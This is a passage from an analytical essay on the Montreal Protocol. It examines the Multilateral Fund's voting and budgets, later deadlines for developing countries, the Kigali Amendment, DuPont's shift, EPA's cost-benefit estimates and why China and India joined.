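An Executive Committee of fourteen parties runs the fund. Article 5 countries choose seven members, the other parties choose seven, and the two groups take turns chairing it. Finland chaired it in the first year, with Mexico as vice-chair. The committee approves each country's overall programme and, under the 1990 rules, every project with incremental costs above $500,000, which would include the refrigerator factory. A country that disagreed with a decision on a smaller project could ask the committee to review it.

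Members try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of each group, so neither group can outvote the other, however much money the donors provide. For example, if all fourteen members vote and a proposal has the support of all seven donors and three recipients, it reaches the required ten votes but still fails because three of seven recipients is not a majority.

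This was unusual for an aid body. At the World Bank, for example, richer countries have more votes because they hold more shares. Talbot reports that the United States received a permanent seat in return for its large contribution. The committee's terms of reference do not provide for one, so the seat must have come from an informal understanding among the donors.

The voting rule reflected a disagreement about who should run the fund. Developing countries wanted an executive committee under the direct authority of the parties. One major contributor, unnamed in UNEP's report, agreed to take part only if the fund used existing agencies and did not create a new bureaucracy. Both got much of what they wanted. The committee makes the decisions, while the World Bank manages investment projects, the UN Development Programme helps with feasibility studies, and UNEP handles information and promotion.

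According to Zhao and Ortolano, a country that wanted support had to write a programme with proposed policies, set up institutions to carry it out and report its progress every year. Because funding depended on these steps, governments had a reason to build a working ozone office years before they had to make any cuts.

### Compliance that depends on help

A developing country that closes its CFC plants cannot easily reopen them, while a donor can stop paying at any time. The parties addressed this imbalance in the amended Article 5. Paragraph 5 states that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promises of money and technology. Paragraphs 6 and 7 set out what happens if the help is inadequate:

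1. The country notifies the Ozone Secretariat in writing that it has taken all practicable steps but cannot meet some or all of its obligations because of inadequate help.
2. The Secretariat sends the notice to all parties, which decide on "appropriate action" at their next meeting.
3. Until that meeting, nobody may use the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the country. The meeting can extend this protection.

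The decision in the second step needs a majority of both groups if consensus fails, so the donors cannot dismiss a complaint by themselves.

These paragraphs did not give developing countries a right to stop complying whenever the money ran short. A notice does not cancel any obligation, and the country must have tried to comply before giving one. The procedure that a notice suspends was also fairly gentle. A committee of five parties would look into a case, seek an "amicable resolution" and report to the full meeting, which could respond by offering more assistance. Article 5 countries could also delay the cuts for ten years, so they had few obligations at first.

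The clause was more useful as leverage over donors. Any government could now cite the treaty when it linked its own performance to theirs. The Chinese government made this link in general terms in 1996, when it indicated that it would meet the Protocol's requirements if it received enough money and the necessary technology.

### The fear of a precedent

The donors worried that if they paid for ozone, they would also have to pay for climate change, which would cost far more. The unnamed contributor in London said the programme should not be seen as a precedent for other negotiations "where conditions might well be different". Talbot attributes the same concern to the United States. The donors had reason to worry, because Tolba told the meeting that success would give impetus to treaties on climate and biological diversity, and many delegations hoped for something similar.

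The parties responded to the donors in the last paragraph of Article 10, which states that the mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. They also changed the Protocol's preamble, which now describes the necessary funds as predictable and expected to make "a substantial difference", and ozone depletion as a "scientifically established problem".

This wording closely follows the conditions that Sununu had said Bush required for any such fund: adequate scientific evidence of the cause, strong evidence that the money would work, and reasonable and predictable costs. Talbot notes that some people doubted at the time that aid for global warming could meet them. The preamble therefore gave the United States an argument for treating ozone as a special case.

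The clause gave the donors the legal protection they wanted, since no country could cite Article 10 as a reason why they owed money for something else, but it achieved much less politically. Talbot writes that most delegates, including the Americans, agreed that they had set an important precedent. Less than two years later, governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in which developed countries promised to help meet the "agreed full incremental costs" of developing countries' measures. Under the convention, how far developing countries carried out their commitments would depend on the help they received.

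### What the fund has spent

The parties set a new budget every three years, after their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates what developing countries need. The table combines a Multilateral Fund list for the first four periods with later decisions. It takes the decisions for 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 from *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* and *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges*, two articles by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research organisation that reports on UN negotiations.

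| Period | Budget |
|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | $160 million at first, raised to $200 million in June 1991 |
| 1994–1996 | $510 million |
| 1997–1999 | $540 million |
| 2000–2002 | $475.7 million |
| 2021–2023 | $540 million, of which $475 million was new money |
| 2024–2026 | Just under $1 billion, the largest ever at the time |
| 2027–2029 | $695 million, of which $360 million is new money |

The budgets for the six completed or current periods in the table come to about $3.2 billion, and the table omits six periods between 2003 and 2020. Total funding since 1991 is therefore several billion dollars. Adding up the budgets would slightly overstate the total, because a budget can include unspent money from the previous period.

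The parties agreed the latest budget, $695 million, in Kigali in November 2026. The assessment panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The budget is a little over half of the lower estimate, and the new contributions are about a quarter below those for 2021 to 2023.

This could mean that donors are losing interest now that every country has joined, though they could also reasonably ask why the fund needed more when it already held the other $335 million unspent. The Ozone Secretariat describes the package as adequate. Most of the money now goes to phasing out HCFCs, weaker ozone-depleting substitutes for CFCs, and to reducing hydrofluorocarbons under the Kigali Amendment. By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage plans for hydrofluorocarbons in 91 countries at a cost of $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million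 per country, according to an Ozone Secretariat briefing.

### Slow projects and perverse incentives

The fund started slowly. A year after the London meeting, the parties had approved just over $9 million of projects for 1991. China, its most important recipient, did not have an approved country programme until March 1993. Zhao and Ortolano found that Chinese companies did not know how to write proposals that met the fund's requirements and that the ministries could give them little help. In 1996 China's production of ozone-depleting substances was 94 per cent above the target in its own programme, and its consumption was 65 per cent above.

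These targets were voluntary, though. By the end of 1999, China had met the binding freeze on CFCs on time and the binding freeze on halons early. Zhao and Ortolano credit the fund with much of this improvement, because it paid for training and data systems and China wanted to keep qualifying for money. From 1995, the fund also offered to finance whole industries instead of single factories, releasing money each year if the country met that year's target. China began with halons in 1998, and its halon production and consumption fell.

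Their account relies heavily on interviews with Chinese officials, many of whom worked with the fund's money and may have overstated its importance. But the study also describes the fund's shortcomings. More than a thousand small foam manufacturers received nothing, and many had never heard of the fund or of the requirement to cut CFCs. The fund's committee responded in 1996 by letting small firms apply together.

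Paying to remove CFCs also gives recipients a reason to overstate how much they use. China's industrial ministries qualified for more money if they reported higher consumption in their sectors. The national agency could not check these figures properly until 1997, when it brought in local environmental bureaus to collect their own data.

A company might also build a CFC plant knowing that the fund would later pay to convert or close it. The parties had foreseen part of this problem in London, where their list of eligible costs allowed for cut-off dates for plants that closed early. In July 1995 the Executive Committee decided not to pay for converting any capacity installed after 25 July that year. This removed the incentive to build new plants, but factories built in the five years after the London meeting could still qualify.

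Donors caused delays as well. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects because contributions had arrived late. Zhao and Ortolano report that some experts suspected donors of slowing their payments once developing countries had ratified, as recipients had feared. Economic crisis is a more innocent explanation for part of the shortfall. The Soviet Union, with Ukraine and Byelorussia, owed almost 14 per cent of the fund's first budget, and its successor states were in crisis by 1994.

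The link between money and membership could also work against the treaty. China wanted to test alternatives to methyl bromide, a pesticide covered by the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, before deciding whether to ratify the amendment, but it could not receive further money for demonstration projects until it ratified. Zhao and Ortolano reported in 2003 that China still had not ratified it.

### The dispute over patents

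In London, India and China made clear that they would need access to the substitute chemicals as well as funding. The industrialised countries refused to give up patent rights, saying that doing so would undermine international agreements on patents and copyright. Their companies had spent heavily on the substitutes. William Reilly, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, put American industry's research costs at $3 billion.

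The compromise was to pay for the patents instead of overriding them. The list of incremental costs includes patents, designs and extra royalties, so a refrigerator maker in an Article 5 country could license a technology at the donors' expense. Some of that money would return to companies in the donor countries, which probably made the fund easier to defend there. Several delegations in London saw a danger in this, and one warned that protecting the environment should not become an opportunity for a few firms to make "exorbitant profits".

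Talbot reports that Western companies also proposed joint ventures to make substitutes in India. DuPont, the American chemical company, would take part only if it kept control of the technology and safety standards and received compensation. India sought partners that would supply its own factories and also export substitutes to other developing countries. Even when a fund can pay for a licence, a company can refuse to sell one to a future competitor.

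## The view that later deadlines made joining affordable

Developing countries had no fund before 1990, but the treaty offered them extra time from the start. On this view, the extra time made universal membership possible. A poor country could join at once, keep using CFCs for years at little cost, and eventually meet the same limit as everyone else.

### Who qualified and what they received

Article 5 of the 1987 text, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Communities, set two conditions for later deadlines. A party had to be a developing country, a term the treaty did not define, and it had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per person a year. It did not have to pass an income test. The treaty weights chemicals by the damage they do to the ozone layer, so the limit was equivalent to 300 grams of CFC-11 or 30 grams of halon-1301 per person a year.

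A country that met both conditions could delay each CFC and halon limit by ten years, as long as it stayed under 0.3 kilograms per person in the meantime.

The later cuts also needed a baseline, the level from which a percentage cut is measured. Developed countries used their 1986 consumption. Article 5 countries used their average consumption for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. For a country of 50 million people, the per-person limit came to 15,000 tonnes. If the country averaged 6,000 tonnes in 1995 to 1997, that lower figure was its baseline, and a 50 per cent cut would leave it with 3,000 tonnes. A 1986 baseline would have limited such a country to what it consumed when it had few refrigerators.

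The parties kept this formula when they rewrote Article 5 in London in 1990. The Ozone Secretariat's text of the London Amendment adds a cap of 0.2 kilograms per person and a 1998 to 2000 baseline for newly controlled chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride. The bigger change was to the dates for CFCs, which UNEP's report of the meeting lists for developed countries.

| Agreed in | Limit on CFC consumption | Developed countries | Article 5 countries |
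|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| | 20% below baseline | July 1993 | July 2003 |
| | 50% below baseline | July 1998 | July 2008 |
| London, 1990 | 50% below baseline | January 1995 | January 2005 |
| | 85% below baseline | January 1997 | January 2007 |
| | Zero | January 2000 | January 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% below baseline | January 1994 | No change |
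| | Zero | January 1996 | No change |

The Copenhagen meeting widened the gap between the two final dates from ten years to fourteen. According to the Ozone Secretariat's 1993 handbook, the Copenhagen text barred the parties from applying earlier dates to Article 5 countries until they had reviewed those countries' situation, which they had to do by 1995. The 2010 date remained in place after that review.

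### How a delay lowers the cost

A delay saves money even if the eventual cost stays the same. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a government can cover a bill of $100 million due in ten years by setting aside $61 million today. The bill is also likely to shrink. Over ten years, many factories would replace worn-out machinery anyway and could buy equipment that doesn't need CFCs. Developed countries would already have paid to develop the substitutes. Duncan Brack of the think tank Chatham House writes in Climate Home News that industry found replacements much faster than predicted once companies understood that the market for the old chemicals would end permanently.

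A later deadline is of little use to a country that can no longer buy the chemicals, so the treaty also protected supply. Even after their own phase-out date, developed countries could make up to 15 per cent of their 1986 output for Article 5 countries. That was about 160,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, based on the production figures in the handbook. All developing countries together had consumed about 141,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986. Under a provision added in the London text, an Article 5 country that still could not obtain enough could notify the Secretariat, and the other parties would then have to consider what to do.

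Letting these countries wait also did little harm to the ozone layer at first, because they accounted for only 12 per cent of world consumption in 1986. The danger was that their consumption would grow in the meantime.

### What 0.3 kilograms per person allowed

China had about 1.1 billion people. At 0.3 kilograms each, it could lawfully have consumed 330,000 tonnes a year as a member of the treaty. The handbook puts reported world production in 1986 at 1,148,585 tonnes, so China's allowance alone came to 29 per cent of it. (The cap uses weighted tonnes and the world total does not, but with weighting the share is still about a quarter.)

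China's actual consumption was far lower. The handbook estimates that all the developing countries then outside the treaty, including China and India, consumed 74,943 tonnes in 1986. Even if China had used all of that, its allowance would have been more than four times its consumption. Developing countries had around 4 billion people, so their combined allowance was about 1.2 million tonnes, slightly more than the world consumed in 1986.

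These were ceilings, and few countries could have built enough factories to reach them in ten years. But the figures show how little Article 5 required of China at first. China could have joined in 1988, quadrupled its consumption and still complied fully until 1999.

Other developing countries found the cap more of a burden. One delegate told the London meeting that the CFC quota on national industries had forced the country to turn away investors. The delegate also complained that developing countries had to bring production and consumption to 70 per cent below the level of developed countries. That figure makes sense if the delegate was comparing the cap of 0.3 kilograms per person with about 1 kilogram per person in rich countries. Joining therefore put almost no burden on a country far below the cap, but it did burden one that was approaching it.

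### Enough for some countries but not for others

The ten-year delay was available from September 1987, but China and India joined only after the London meeting, which did not lengthen it. The 1987 text would have required them to halve their CFC consumption by 2008, while the London terms required them to end it by 2010. They had turned down the easier timetable, then accepted the harder one when it came with a fund and promises of technology.

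This is strong evidence that the delay alone was not enough for the two largest outsiders, though they may still have valued it. Both knew that the other countries wanted them to join, so they could hold out for money even if the delay had already covered most of their costs.

The later deadlines may have been enough to persuade some smaller countries to join. Mexico, Nigeria and several other developing countries joined in 1988, before there was a fund, though they may have had other reasons, such as concern about the ozone layer or fear of losing trade.

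It is harder to test whether the delay was necessary, because no country that qualified for it had to join without it. The size of the fund suggests that India did need it. Without Article 5, India would have had to stop using CFCs by 2000, a deadline later moved up to 1996 at Copenhagen, with an allocation far smaller than its environment minister's estimate of the cost. The delay let donors refill the fund several times before the main costs came due. A shorter delay would probably have required a much larger fund.

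Some countries also value the extra time even without the money. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA 2026), a campaign group, counts 147 Article 5 countries and notes that the Republic of Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates do not ask for money from the fund. All three are rich enough to pay for their own conversions, but they still have the later deadlines.

### Falling between the two categories

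At the London meeting, a developing country that UNEP's report does not name said its consumption per person left it "awkwardly" between the ordinary rules and Article 5. It had not joined the Protocol, and its delegate asked the parties to accommodate countries in this position as soon as possible.

The threshold could be harsh. Suppose a country of 40 million people used 6,000 tonnes in 1986 and 14,000 tonnes in 1990. That is 0.35 kilograms per person in 1990, above the 0.3-kilogram limit, so Article 5 does not apply. If the country joins, it has to return to 6,000 tonnes at once, fall to 3,000 by 1995 and reach zero by 2000. If it first cuts its use by just over 2,000 tonnes, to below 12,000, it qualifies for Article 5, which delays its obligations by ten years and means no freeze until 1999.

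A party that started above the threshold could still qualify if its consumption fell below 0.3 kilograms per person by 1 January 1999. This gave countries just above the threshold a good reason to cut consumption, but did little for those far above it.

### The incentive to expand before the freeze

The baseline year for developed countries was 1986, which had already ended when they adopted the treaty, so they could not raise their baseline by using more CFCs, except through factories already under construction. Article 5 countries had more than seven years' notice of their baseline period, 1995 to 1997. Any of them consuming less than 0.3 kilograms per person could increase its future allowance by consuming more in those years.

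The London timetable shows how much it stood to gain. Suppose a country uses one extra tonne in each of the three baseline years, which raises its baseline by one tonne. It can then use:

- one extra tonne a year from mid-1999 to the end of 2004, or 5.5 tonnes in total;
- half a tonne a year in 2005 and 2006, or 1 tonne in total;
- 0.15 tonnes a year from 2007 to 2009, or 0.45 tonnes in total.

Three extra tonnes in the baseline years therefore allow almost seven more tonnes later. The extra allowance helps only if the country wants to use it, as a government expecting rapid growth in refrigerator sales would have.

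The evidence that countries acted on this incentive is weak. China exceeded its consumption target in 1996, the middle baseline year. It may have done so to raise its baseline, but the slow conversion projects that Zhao and Ortolano describe would also explain the excess.

### The Kigali Amendment

Negotiators used later deadlines again in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), and this time they divided the developing countries into two groups.

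| Group | Baseline years | Freeze | First cut | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2011–2013 | None | 2019 | 85% below baseline by 2036 |
| Article 5, Group 1: most developing countries, including China and Brazil | 2020–2022 | 2024 | 2029 | 80% below baseline by 2045 |
| Article 5, Group 2: India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 2028 | 2032 | 85% below baseline by 2047 |

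Brack reports that China and India at first opposed any amendment, partly to protect their growing export markets. There were also doubts that the substitutes would work well in very hot countries, which make up most of Group 2. He attributes the eventual agreement to more than the later deadlines, including better substitutes, offers of more money, years of American diplomacy and new rules in developed countries that were closing their markets to HFCs.

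Countries with extreme heat can also claim an exemption that delays their freeze by another four years. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025* reports that no country had made full use of it by the end of 2025.

India ratified the amendment in September 2021, more than six years before its freeze begins. Later deadlines should encourage this kind of early commitment because the costs come late. But Iran, Iraq and Qatar have the same late dates and have not ratified. By 18 November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties (89 per cent) had ratified, according to allAfrica, compared with seven of the ten countries in Group 2. The later deadlines probably did not cause Group 2's lower rate. Its members received the latest dates because they were the most reluctant, so a simple comparison makes later deadlines look less effective than they are.

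The remaining countries are joining slowly. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) recorded 169 ratifications a year earlier.

*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a statistical study, finds that the amendment sharply reduced HFC emissions among countries that joined, and attributes this to the Protocol's practice of denying benefits to outsiders. But the amendment's own ban on HFC trade with non-parties does not begin until 2033, so any effect the ban has had so far must come from countries anticipating it. The finding also provides little evidence about later deadlines, because most developing countries had no binding limit before 2024.

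The baseline problem has returned with HFCs. A Group 1 country's baseline is its average HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022 plus 65 per cent of its earlier baseline for HCFCs, the chemicals that HFCs often replace. The added HCFC share leaves room for users who still have to switch from HCFCs, but it can make the baseline very generous. EIA calculates that Bhutan's HFC consumption averaged 6,495 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while its baseline was set at 13,105 tonnes. Bhutan can therefore make its 10 per cent cut by 2029 and still use 82 per cent more than it did in the baseline years. Of the 84 national plans that the Multilateral Fund had approved by June 2026, 69 allowed growth of this kind.

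EIA campaigns for faster cuts, and a high limit does not force anyone to use more HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat reports that HFC consumption in Article 5 countries began to fall in 2023. By 2024 Brazil was using 18 per cent less than its average for the baseline years, and Thailand 24 per cent less. But importers stocking up during the baseline years could also explain these drops. Nigeria's consumption rose by 25 per cent over the same period, so there is no general pattern.

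The United Arab Emirates is a more worrying case. In 2024, the first of its baseline years, it reported the second-highest HFC consumption of any Article 5 country, over 20 per cent more than India and Brazil combined. Stockpiling or a boom in air conditioning could explain this, and either would raise the baseline even if the country did not intend to.

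## The view that ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem

The fourth view is that the negotiators in Montreal succeeded mainly because they happened to face an easy problem. CFCs threatened people with cancer, a few companies made most of the supply, and the largest of them came to expect a profit from replacing it. The United States would have gained from cutting its own use even if no other country had done the same. If this view is right, many different treaties could have succeeded, and the Protocol is a poor template for harder problems.

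### A frightening harm with a disputed cause

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein stresses how easily people could picture the danger. American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half soon after the first warnings in 1974. They feared skin cancer, and giving up the sprays was a small sacrifice.

The cause of ozone depletion was less settled than people now tend to remember. Around 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent, then lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1982 and 1983. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), a study of DuPont, Maxwell and Briscoe point out that scientists still disagreed about the Antarctic hole when governments signed the Protocol. Aircraft measurements tied the hole to chlorine only afterwards. In March 1988 an international panel reported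 that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent.

Scientific certainty therefore can't explain the 1987 agreement, although it does help to explain why governments agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990.

### Few producers and low costs for consumers

Fewer than six companies dominated CFC production, so governments had few firms to persuade and few factories to watch. In the mid-1970s DuPont alone had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

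Users were far more numerous, but most had little reason to fight because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a finished product. In the refrigerator example above, the more expensive refrigerant adds $1 to each machine. When American food packagers agreed to give up CFCs in 1988, their spokesman expected no noticeable cost to consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, disputes that the Protocol achieved its goals at minimal cost. New compressors and production lines cost more than the chemicals, but companies could spread that expense over years.

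Substitutes were within reach in 1987 but not ready for sale. DuPont had identified several candidates by the late 1970s and found them all too toxic or too expensive. In March 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that the leading candidates still faced at least five years of safety tests. DuPont had recently abandoned a promising solvent because it poisoned laboratory animals. The negotiators had agreed to halve CFC use before anyone knew which replacements would pass the tests.

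### How DuPont changed its position

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat to health or the environment. It also campaigned against restrictions, warning that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. Despite the campaign, Johnson Wax and other consumer companies dropped CFC propellants, and in 1978 the United States banned most of the remaining uses in sprays.

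The ban left American producers with too much capacity. CFC prices hardly rose in real terms for more than a decade, while European competitors kept their aerosol customers. DuPont's product therefore became less profitable, and the company had a strong reason to want any further limits to apply to Europe too. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider controls in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against them. The pressure for controls faded under President Reagan, and the company stopped funding its research on substitutes.

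In June 1986, a year after British scientists reported the ozone hole, DuPont's scientists reviewed the evidence and found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. The company's environmental manager also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. That September, DuPont announced its support for international limits.

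Maxwell and Briscoe consider this the critical moment in the controversy. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and few firms had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs were freely available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict the supply. Maxwell and Briscoe had help from DuPont officials, but their account is less flattering than the company's claim that it simply followed the science.

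DuPont still wanted to move slowly. *Du Pont*, a critical case study, quotes the company's 1987 testimony to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". The EPA wanted a phase-out within about ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty or thirty. DuPont accepted the Protocol's 50 per cent cut partly because domestic law might have been stricter.

On 24 March 1988, nine days after the date of the scientific panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The head of the EPA did not call for a complete phase-out until September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). By 1991, DuPont executives were urging the agency to speed up.

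European producers took longer to accept controls. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its largest producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), strongly influenced government policy. In 1987, the European Community wanted a freeze, while the United States was proposing cuts of 95 per cent. By the London meeting of 1990, ICI also saw a business in substitutes. Falkner (2005) argues that companies' choices about technology shaped the ozone rules as well as being shaped by them.

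Profits from CFC substitutes were never assured. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning, or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether, instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvent. Some incentives also discouraged producers from introducing substitutes. A quota on CFCs raises their price, so quota holders can profit from the shortage, and EPA worried that producers might delay substitutes to prolong it. Congress taxed CFC sales from 1989, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*.

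### What the cuts were worth to the United States

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated the benefits and costs to the United States under several scenarios. The money figures below are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Scenario | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit | Ozone loss by 2075 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | – | 50% | 50% |
| International CFC freeze only | 3,314 | 7 | 3,307 | 6.9% | 7.6% |
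| Montreal terms, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Montreal terms, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 | 27.4% | 49.0% |

Nearly all the benefits came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. EPA expected 3.7 million extra deaths among Americans born before 2075 if there were no controls. It valued each life at $3 million and discounted future benefits and costs at 2 per cent a year. The discount rate affected the result most, but even at 6 per cent the benefits of the Montreal terms were about twelve times the costs. EPA capped ozone loss in its estimates at 50 per cent because its model was unreliable beyond that point.

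By these figures, acting alone would have returned about $65 for every dollar the United States spent. But it would only have delayed the damage, and the ozone layer would still have lost almost half its ozone by 2100. EPA also assumed that American cuts would not affect other countries' CFC use, but American substitutes might have spread abroad, or CFC production might have moved there.

Sunstein uses these figures to explain American enthusiasm for the treaty, but EPA published them in August 1988, after the United States had ratified it. An earlier estimate did reach the White House before ratification. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a May 1987 memo from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, put the benefits of a freeze and a 20 per cent cut at about 100 times the costs. A further 30 per cent cut also looked worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin.

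The cabinet was fighting over that further cut. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies opposed it, while the State Department and EPA wanted it. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled every option that State and EPA supported. The National Security Archive, which published the documents in *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), believes the economists' analysis must have played a major role, but calls what happened in those six days something of a mystery. Lee Thomas, then head of EPA, told TIME that Reagan was especially supportive once it was clear that business backed the treaty and a market for alternatives existed.

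### When a large country gains by acting alone

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by not cutting, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if everyone had cut. Sunstein argues that ozone did not have this structure, because the United States and other key countries gained from cutting by themselves. Another of EPA's scenarios supports him. If other countries kept to the Montreal terms, going on to an 80 per cent cut would cost the United States an extra $3 billion and bring it an extra $14 billion, so it had reason to cut more even when others were already cutting.

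A country in this position can start a treaty without waiting for anyone. That helps reach the tipping point in Barrett's trade theory, because a large market is in the treaty from the beginning. But it also makes free riding safer, because an outsider that expects the United States to cut anyway will benefit from those cuts whether or not it joins. It therefore needs some other reason to join.

The United States had a strong reason to supply one. By EPA's figures, moving from American action alone to an international treaty on the same terms raised American benefits by $2,202 billion at no extra cost to American users. Tightening the treaty from an international freeze to the Montreal terms added only $261 billion, so bringing in other countries was worth about eight times as much to Americans as making the treaty stricter. Much of the gain from bringing in other countries came from Europe,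 Japan and the Soviet Union, which did not need payment. Even so, the $60 million the United States offered the Multilateral Fund for its first three years was tiny by comparison.

American officials appeared reluctant to act alone. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Domestic Policy Council with the President Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), talking points for the meeting of 18 June, warned that the country could not protect the ozone layer by itself, and that unilateral controls would make American industry less competitive and give foreign producers a free ride. The State Department expected the courts to force EPA to impose such controls if the negotiations failed. Without a treaty, American companies would therefore probably have faced regulation that did not apply to their foreign competitors.

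### Did countries cut without the treaty?

In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested whether the CFC cuts of the late 1980s looked like cooperation. They compared countries' cuts with their national incomes, allowing for differences in how much each country valued the ozone layer. Richer countries cut more, as one would expect if each chose what was best for itself given what the others were doing. Sandler and Murdoch's earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, called the cuts "entirely consistent with non-cooperative behavior".

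The data may be too weak to support this conclusion. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that most of the emission figures were imputed, or estimated where no measurements existed. They showed larger cuts than countries had reported to UNEP, and the estimation method may have created the link with income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had only these figures to respond to. That is a fair reason to use them to model what governments believed about each other, but it doesn't show how much any country actually cut.

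Timing is a further difficulty, because governments were negotiating limits during these years and companies expected them. Sunstein himself doubts that all or most of the early cuts would have happened if no obligations had been on the way. In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

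### The comparison with Kyoto

Sunstein's other evidence is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases. The United States led on ozone but refused to ratify Kyoto, while Europe was cautious about ozone and keen on Kyoto, so neither had a fixed attitude to environmental treaties. Sunstein thinks each acted on the costs and benefits it expected, and prominent estimates suggested that Kyoto would cost Americans far more than they would gain. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objects that Sunstein plays down the differences between the two problems and relies too much on cost-benefit analysis.

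Maxwell and Briscoe also doubt that Montreal is a precedent for climate policy. With CFCs, a few strong companies expected to gain and the costs were spread thinly over many users. The costs of controlling greenhouse gases fall on a concentrated group while the benefits are spread widely, so opponents are better organised than supporters.

But Kyoto also had a different design. Barrett notes that its targets covered only five years, it set no limits for developing countries, and it had no effective means of enforcement. Comparing the two treaties therefore can't show whether Montreal did better because ozone depletion was an easier problem or because the treaty was better designed.

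### What favourable conditions leave unexplained

Barrett accepts that the starting conditions for ozone were "unusually favorable" but denies that they made success inevitable. He credits the treaty's payments and trade threats with bringing in countries that might otherwise have stayed out.

Sunstein's own account supports him here. Developing countries did not think the cuts would benefit them enough to justify the cost, so they needed payment. Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, which left many of these countries with less to gain. Murdoch and Sandler's result linking cuts to income, if it holds, also implies that poor countries would have done little voluntarily. The favourable conditions explain why the United States and a few others acted, but not why nearly two hundred governments joined.

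Regulation also created some of the favourable conditions. By September 1987 chemists had identified candidate substitutes, American consumers had abandoned CFC sprays, and the main CFCs earned poor profits. Most of the testing, investment and conversion came later, when companies knew that the old market would close. DuPont's change of position in 1986 is harder to classify because it came a year before the treaty, but the company was reacting to regulation it expected.

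EPA built this effect into its estimates under the name "technological rechanneling". If companies expect limits, they move their research away from CFCs, and countries outside the treaty end up using the new technology too. For the Montreal terms, EPA assumed, based on judgement rather than measurement, that CFC use in developing countries outside the treaty would grow only half as fast as it would without controls. Barrett describes a similar process within the treaty, in which each new substitute allowed the parties to phase out another chemical, which gave companies a reason to look for the next substitute.

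### Conditions the recruitment tools depended on

The trade ban would have had little force if many non-members could easily have made CFCs. It depended on members controlling most of the supply and on customs officers recognising the goods. The fund needed substitutes with a price, so that someone could calculate the incremental cost, and a total bill that donors were willing to pay. Later deadlines for developing countries were safe because those countries used few CFCs at first, and attractive because the technology was likely to improve while they waited.

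Public fear of skin cancer and DuPont's hopes of profit made governments more willing to act, and the American gain from acting alone made the treaty easier to start. But none of the three tools depended on these advantages. Donors had reason to pay for new members only if they gained from other countries' cuts, but they didn't also need to gain from their own.

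## Why China joined in 1991 and India in 1992

The U.S. Department of State's *Montreal Protocol on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1988), a cable to the embassies in Beijing and New Delhi, gave American diplomats five arguments for bringing China and India into the Protocol. The first two were that the danger to the ozone layer was real and that substitutes for the chemicals existed or were on the way. The third was that neither country should want a reputation as a "pollution haven". The fourth was that developing countries had ten extra years to comply. The fifth was that members, including countries that bought Chinese and Indian exports, would ban imports from non-members of the chemicals and of products containing them.

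American diplomats could offer the later deadlines and point to the trade ban more than two years before governments agreed on the Multilateral Fund, but China and India joined only after that agreement. The timing suggests that they joined for the money, but other things also changed in London, and the two governments took different routes into the treaty.

### From refusal to accession

| Date | China | India |
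|---|---|---|
| September 1987 | Takes part in the Montreal conference | Sends an observer |
| March 1989 | Refuses in London to join without aid | Rejects the Protocol in London and asks for a fund |
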